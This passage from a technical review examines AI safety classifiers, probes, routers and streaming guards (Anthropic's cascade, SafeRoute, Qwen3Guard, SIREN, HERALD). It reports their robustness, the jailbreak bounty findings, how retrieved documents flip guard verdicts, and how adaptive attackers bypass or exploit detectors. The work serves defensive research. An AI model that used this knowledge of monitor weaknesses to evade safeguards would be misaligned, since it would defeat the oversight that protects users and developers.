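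Training the probe was difficult because the labels applied to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, and a probe that had to predict the final label from every token would learn to find harmless openings suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t the weight

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

Here z(t) is the averaged score, τ is a constant (1 in their experiments), and the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions have scores of −4, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, so training depends mostly on the most suspicious position and hardly at all on the harmless-looking one. Averaging the scores also prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag.

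The probe produces a running score, so a sudden rise might show roughly when an exchange became harmful. The researchers did not test this and measured only whether the system flagged an exchange at some point. The cascade therefore counts as a method for classifying whole exchanges, not for locating harmful content within them.

To test robustness, they paid people to look for attacks that worked on eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

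| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but finding only one vulnerability in the last system is not enough to show that it is the most robust. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust, because they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at that rate. The tests also differed in which models the systems protected and, in some cases, in the questions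 and rewards.

The 0.050% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the second stage, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. Anthropic's public summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused, some of which may have deserved it. This rate is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers in 2025, but slightly higher than the rate for the two-stage cascade without a probe.

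The probe and the separate classifier also made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, which is probably why combining them worked well. This fits the SelfDefend results. A second detector helps most if it works differently from the first, and less if it is the same model with new instructions.

### Choosing which model should check or answer

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sends a prompt or prompt-response pair to the larger of two guard models when the larger one is likely to correct the smaller one. Its router uses the small guard's hidden state at the last token. In the router's training data, a text is labelled 1 only if the small guard misclassifies it and the large guard classifies it correctly. The large guard can therefore also receive texts that the small one classifies as safe, which a cascade that routes prompts by how suspicious they look would never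 pass on.

On one test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large guard 0.71. An ideal router, which always chooses correctly between them, would reach 0.81 while sending only 5.09% of cases to the large guard. It would beat the large guard alone because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

The actual router was far from ideal, with an average F1 of 0.50 for identifying the cases that needed the large guard. A simpler rule, which used the large guard whenever the small one was uncertain, scored 0.35. A small guard can be wrong with high confidence, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to when the large guard is needed.

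Other routers choose which model will answer the request. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that can use a jailbreak score for this decision. An operator might set a threshold of 0.4 for the whole conversation in a financial application, and 0.65 for only the latest message elsewhere. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that how much such routing reduces harm depends on what the router is compared with. Many studies compare it with the best single model, but some use the test results to choose that model, and those results aren't available in advance.

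Bhatti and Vaddina tested a router on kinds of harmful request that were absent from its training data. The figures are average shares of harmful responses:

| Models available | Best single model, chosen from test results | Best single model, chosen from training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks worse than a single model in the first comparison and slightly better in the second, which is the fair one. Little of this advantage came from matching requests with models. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models, the router sent every test request to the same model that the fair baseline used. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of agents that use tools, a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose a model before the injection arrived.

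All of these systems route whole prompts, conversations or exchanges. No published study appears to isolate how routing different fragments of one prompt to different models affects attack success or detection. An experiment could compare routing by score with random assignment, keeping the fragments, models and total compute the same. It would also need a condition in which one model reads the whole prompt. Anthropic made its classifiers more robust by showing them more of the exchange at once, which is a reason to expect that splitting a prompt would weaken detection somewhat.

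### Qwen3Guard and the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard comes closest to localisation among streaming guards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two versions. The generative version reads a complete text and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The streaming version labels each token of a response as it arrives.

People find it hard to agree on which token makes a response unsafe, so the developers created the token labels automatically from responses already labelled unsafe or controversial:

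1. They cut the response off after a given token and had several language models write continuations.
2. The generative version judged each completed response. The token passed this step if at least 85% of the results were unsafe or controversial. With 20 continuations, that would be 17.
3. Another language model read only the text up to the cut and judged whether it was already unsafe.
4. The first token that met both conditions became the boundary. That token and all later ones received the response's label, and the earlier ones counted as safe.

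The third step is necessary because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. For example, "The chemicals you need are" contains no dangerous information yet but might lead to many unsafe continuations. The labels are limited as location data because they mark where unsafe content begins but not where it ends. If a response gives two sentences of harmful advice and then a paragraph about the weather, that paragraph is labelled unsafe too.

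For the main test, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each response. The guard raised a flag only after labeling two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. In about 86% of 813 responses, the first flagged token was in the sentence the annotators had marked. The developers had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary responses. The start of harm was harder to locate in text that included a model's reasoning, where the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases.

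None of this applies to prompts. The streaming version gives a prompt one verdict, at its last token, so it can't show which part of the prompt is harmful.

The streaming version's F1 on standard tests was only about two points lower than the generative version's. Both sets of averages are somewhat inflated because they use whichever treatment of "controversial" texts worked better on each test, while a company would have to choose one rule before seeing the results. For the 4-billion-parameter generative version, counting controversial texts as safe raised the F1 on one set of prompts from 69.5 to 82.8 but lowered it on another from 90.8 to 76.3.

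### SIREN and HERALD

Two detectors from 2026 use a model's hidden states to classify a text as a whole. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, which averages each layer's hidden states over all tokens. It selects the averaged values that best separate harmful from harmless texts, gives more weight to the more informative layers and passes the result to a small classifier.

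Averaging over tokens removes information about position and could also dilute a short harmful passage. If 20 of 1,000 tokens have a value of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.02. SIREN can run again after each new token of a response, and a rising score gives some idea of when the text became harmful. Used this way, it detected more harmful reasoning than Qwen3Guard's streaming version, although it had not been trained on partial texts.

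On seven standard tests, SIREN's average F1 was between 85.6 and 86.7, depending on the underlying model. The matching guard models scored between 70.7 and 83.4. SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same seven datasets, so its better results on a separate set of reasoning texts are stronger evidence.

Combining several SIREN detectors helped only slightly. The best group of three had an F1 of 87.7, one point above the best single detector, and adding a fourth lowered it to 87.4. One pair scored 85.2, lower than either detector alone.

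HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, uses only the last token's hidden state. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between that state and a direction associated with harm. For harmful prompts the similarity tends to rise from layer to layer, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarises this curve in seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the first layer at which it passes a threshold.

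Jailbreaks typically passed the threshold around layer 7 and social stereotypes around layer 19. Each layer is a stage in processing the whole prompt, so passing the threshold at an early layer does not mean that the harmful text comes early in the prompt.

HERALD's average F1 was 89.3 with OLMo2-7B as the underlying model, compared with 87.8 for the best guard model. On jailbreaks, the paper's results show HERALD beating all the guards only with OLMo2, with an F1 of 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard. With the other three underlying models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, although the paper states that HERALD beat all the guards with every model.

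### How harmless documents change a guard's verdict

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's prompt. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether this added text changes the verdicts of guard models. They gave five guards 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

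The guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the prompts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of prompts, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. When the guards judged responses instead, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

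With safe requests, the guards changed their verdict on about 14% of prompts, but two-thirds of those changes were corrections. Together, the results suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes guards towards a "safe" verdict, which stops them from wrongly flagging some harmless requests but also makes them miss some harmful ones.

One passage was enough to produce most of the changes, so the length of the added text was not the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also changed many verdicts, so relevance was not the main cause either. She and colleagues then told the guards to ignore the documents. This reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards that checked prompts, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

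For localisation, this means a fragment's harmfulness score depends partly on the text around it. If a defender deletes a paragraph and the verdict changes from safe to harmful, the paragraph may have been adversarial text or just a harmless passage that made the guard less likely to flag harmful content. Giving the guard only the user's request avoids this problem, but then the guard can't detect an injection in the documents.

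### Attackers who know the defence

The main tests of SIREN, HERALD and SafeRoute used fixed collections of texts, but an adaptive attacker can change the attack until it works. The SelfDefend and Token Highlighter papers both report that their methods held up well when their developers tested them against adaptive attacks. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

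Anthropic's tests were adaptive in that people could keep trying against a working system. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find such universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find any in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The same caution applies to the later version with the probe, for which Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak by January 2026.

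Anthropic also argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewordings made harmful requests look harmless in the model's internal states too.

Attackers can exploit routing. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knew which model it faced could reduce the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised an injection by 19.6 percentage points. They then used logged runs to estimate the effect on a system that hands flagged tasks to a fallback model. The attack increased estimated harm with some fallback models and reduced it with others. It can reduce harm when the fallback model is easier to attack than the original, because fewer tasks are then flagged and sent to the weaker model. A detector's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how safe the whole system will be.

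They also tried four sets of rules that restrict what an agent may do. None of the injections succeeded in the shared set of tasks used for this test. But the logs were also consistent with the model having recognised the injections, so the rules may not be the only reason they failed.
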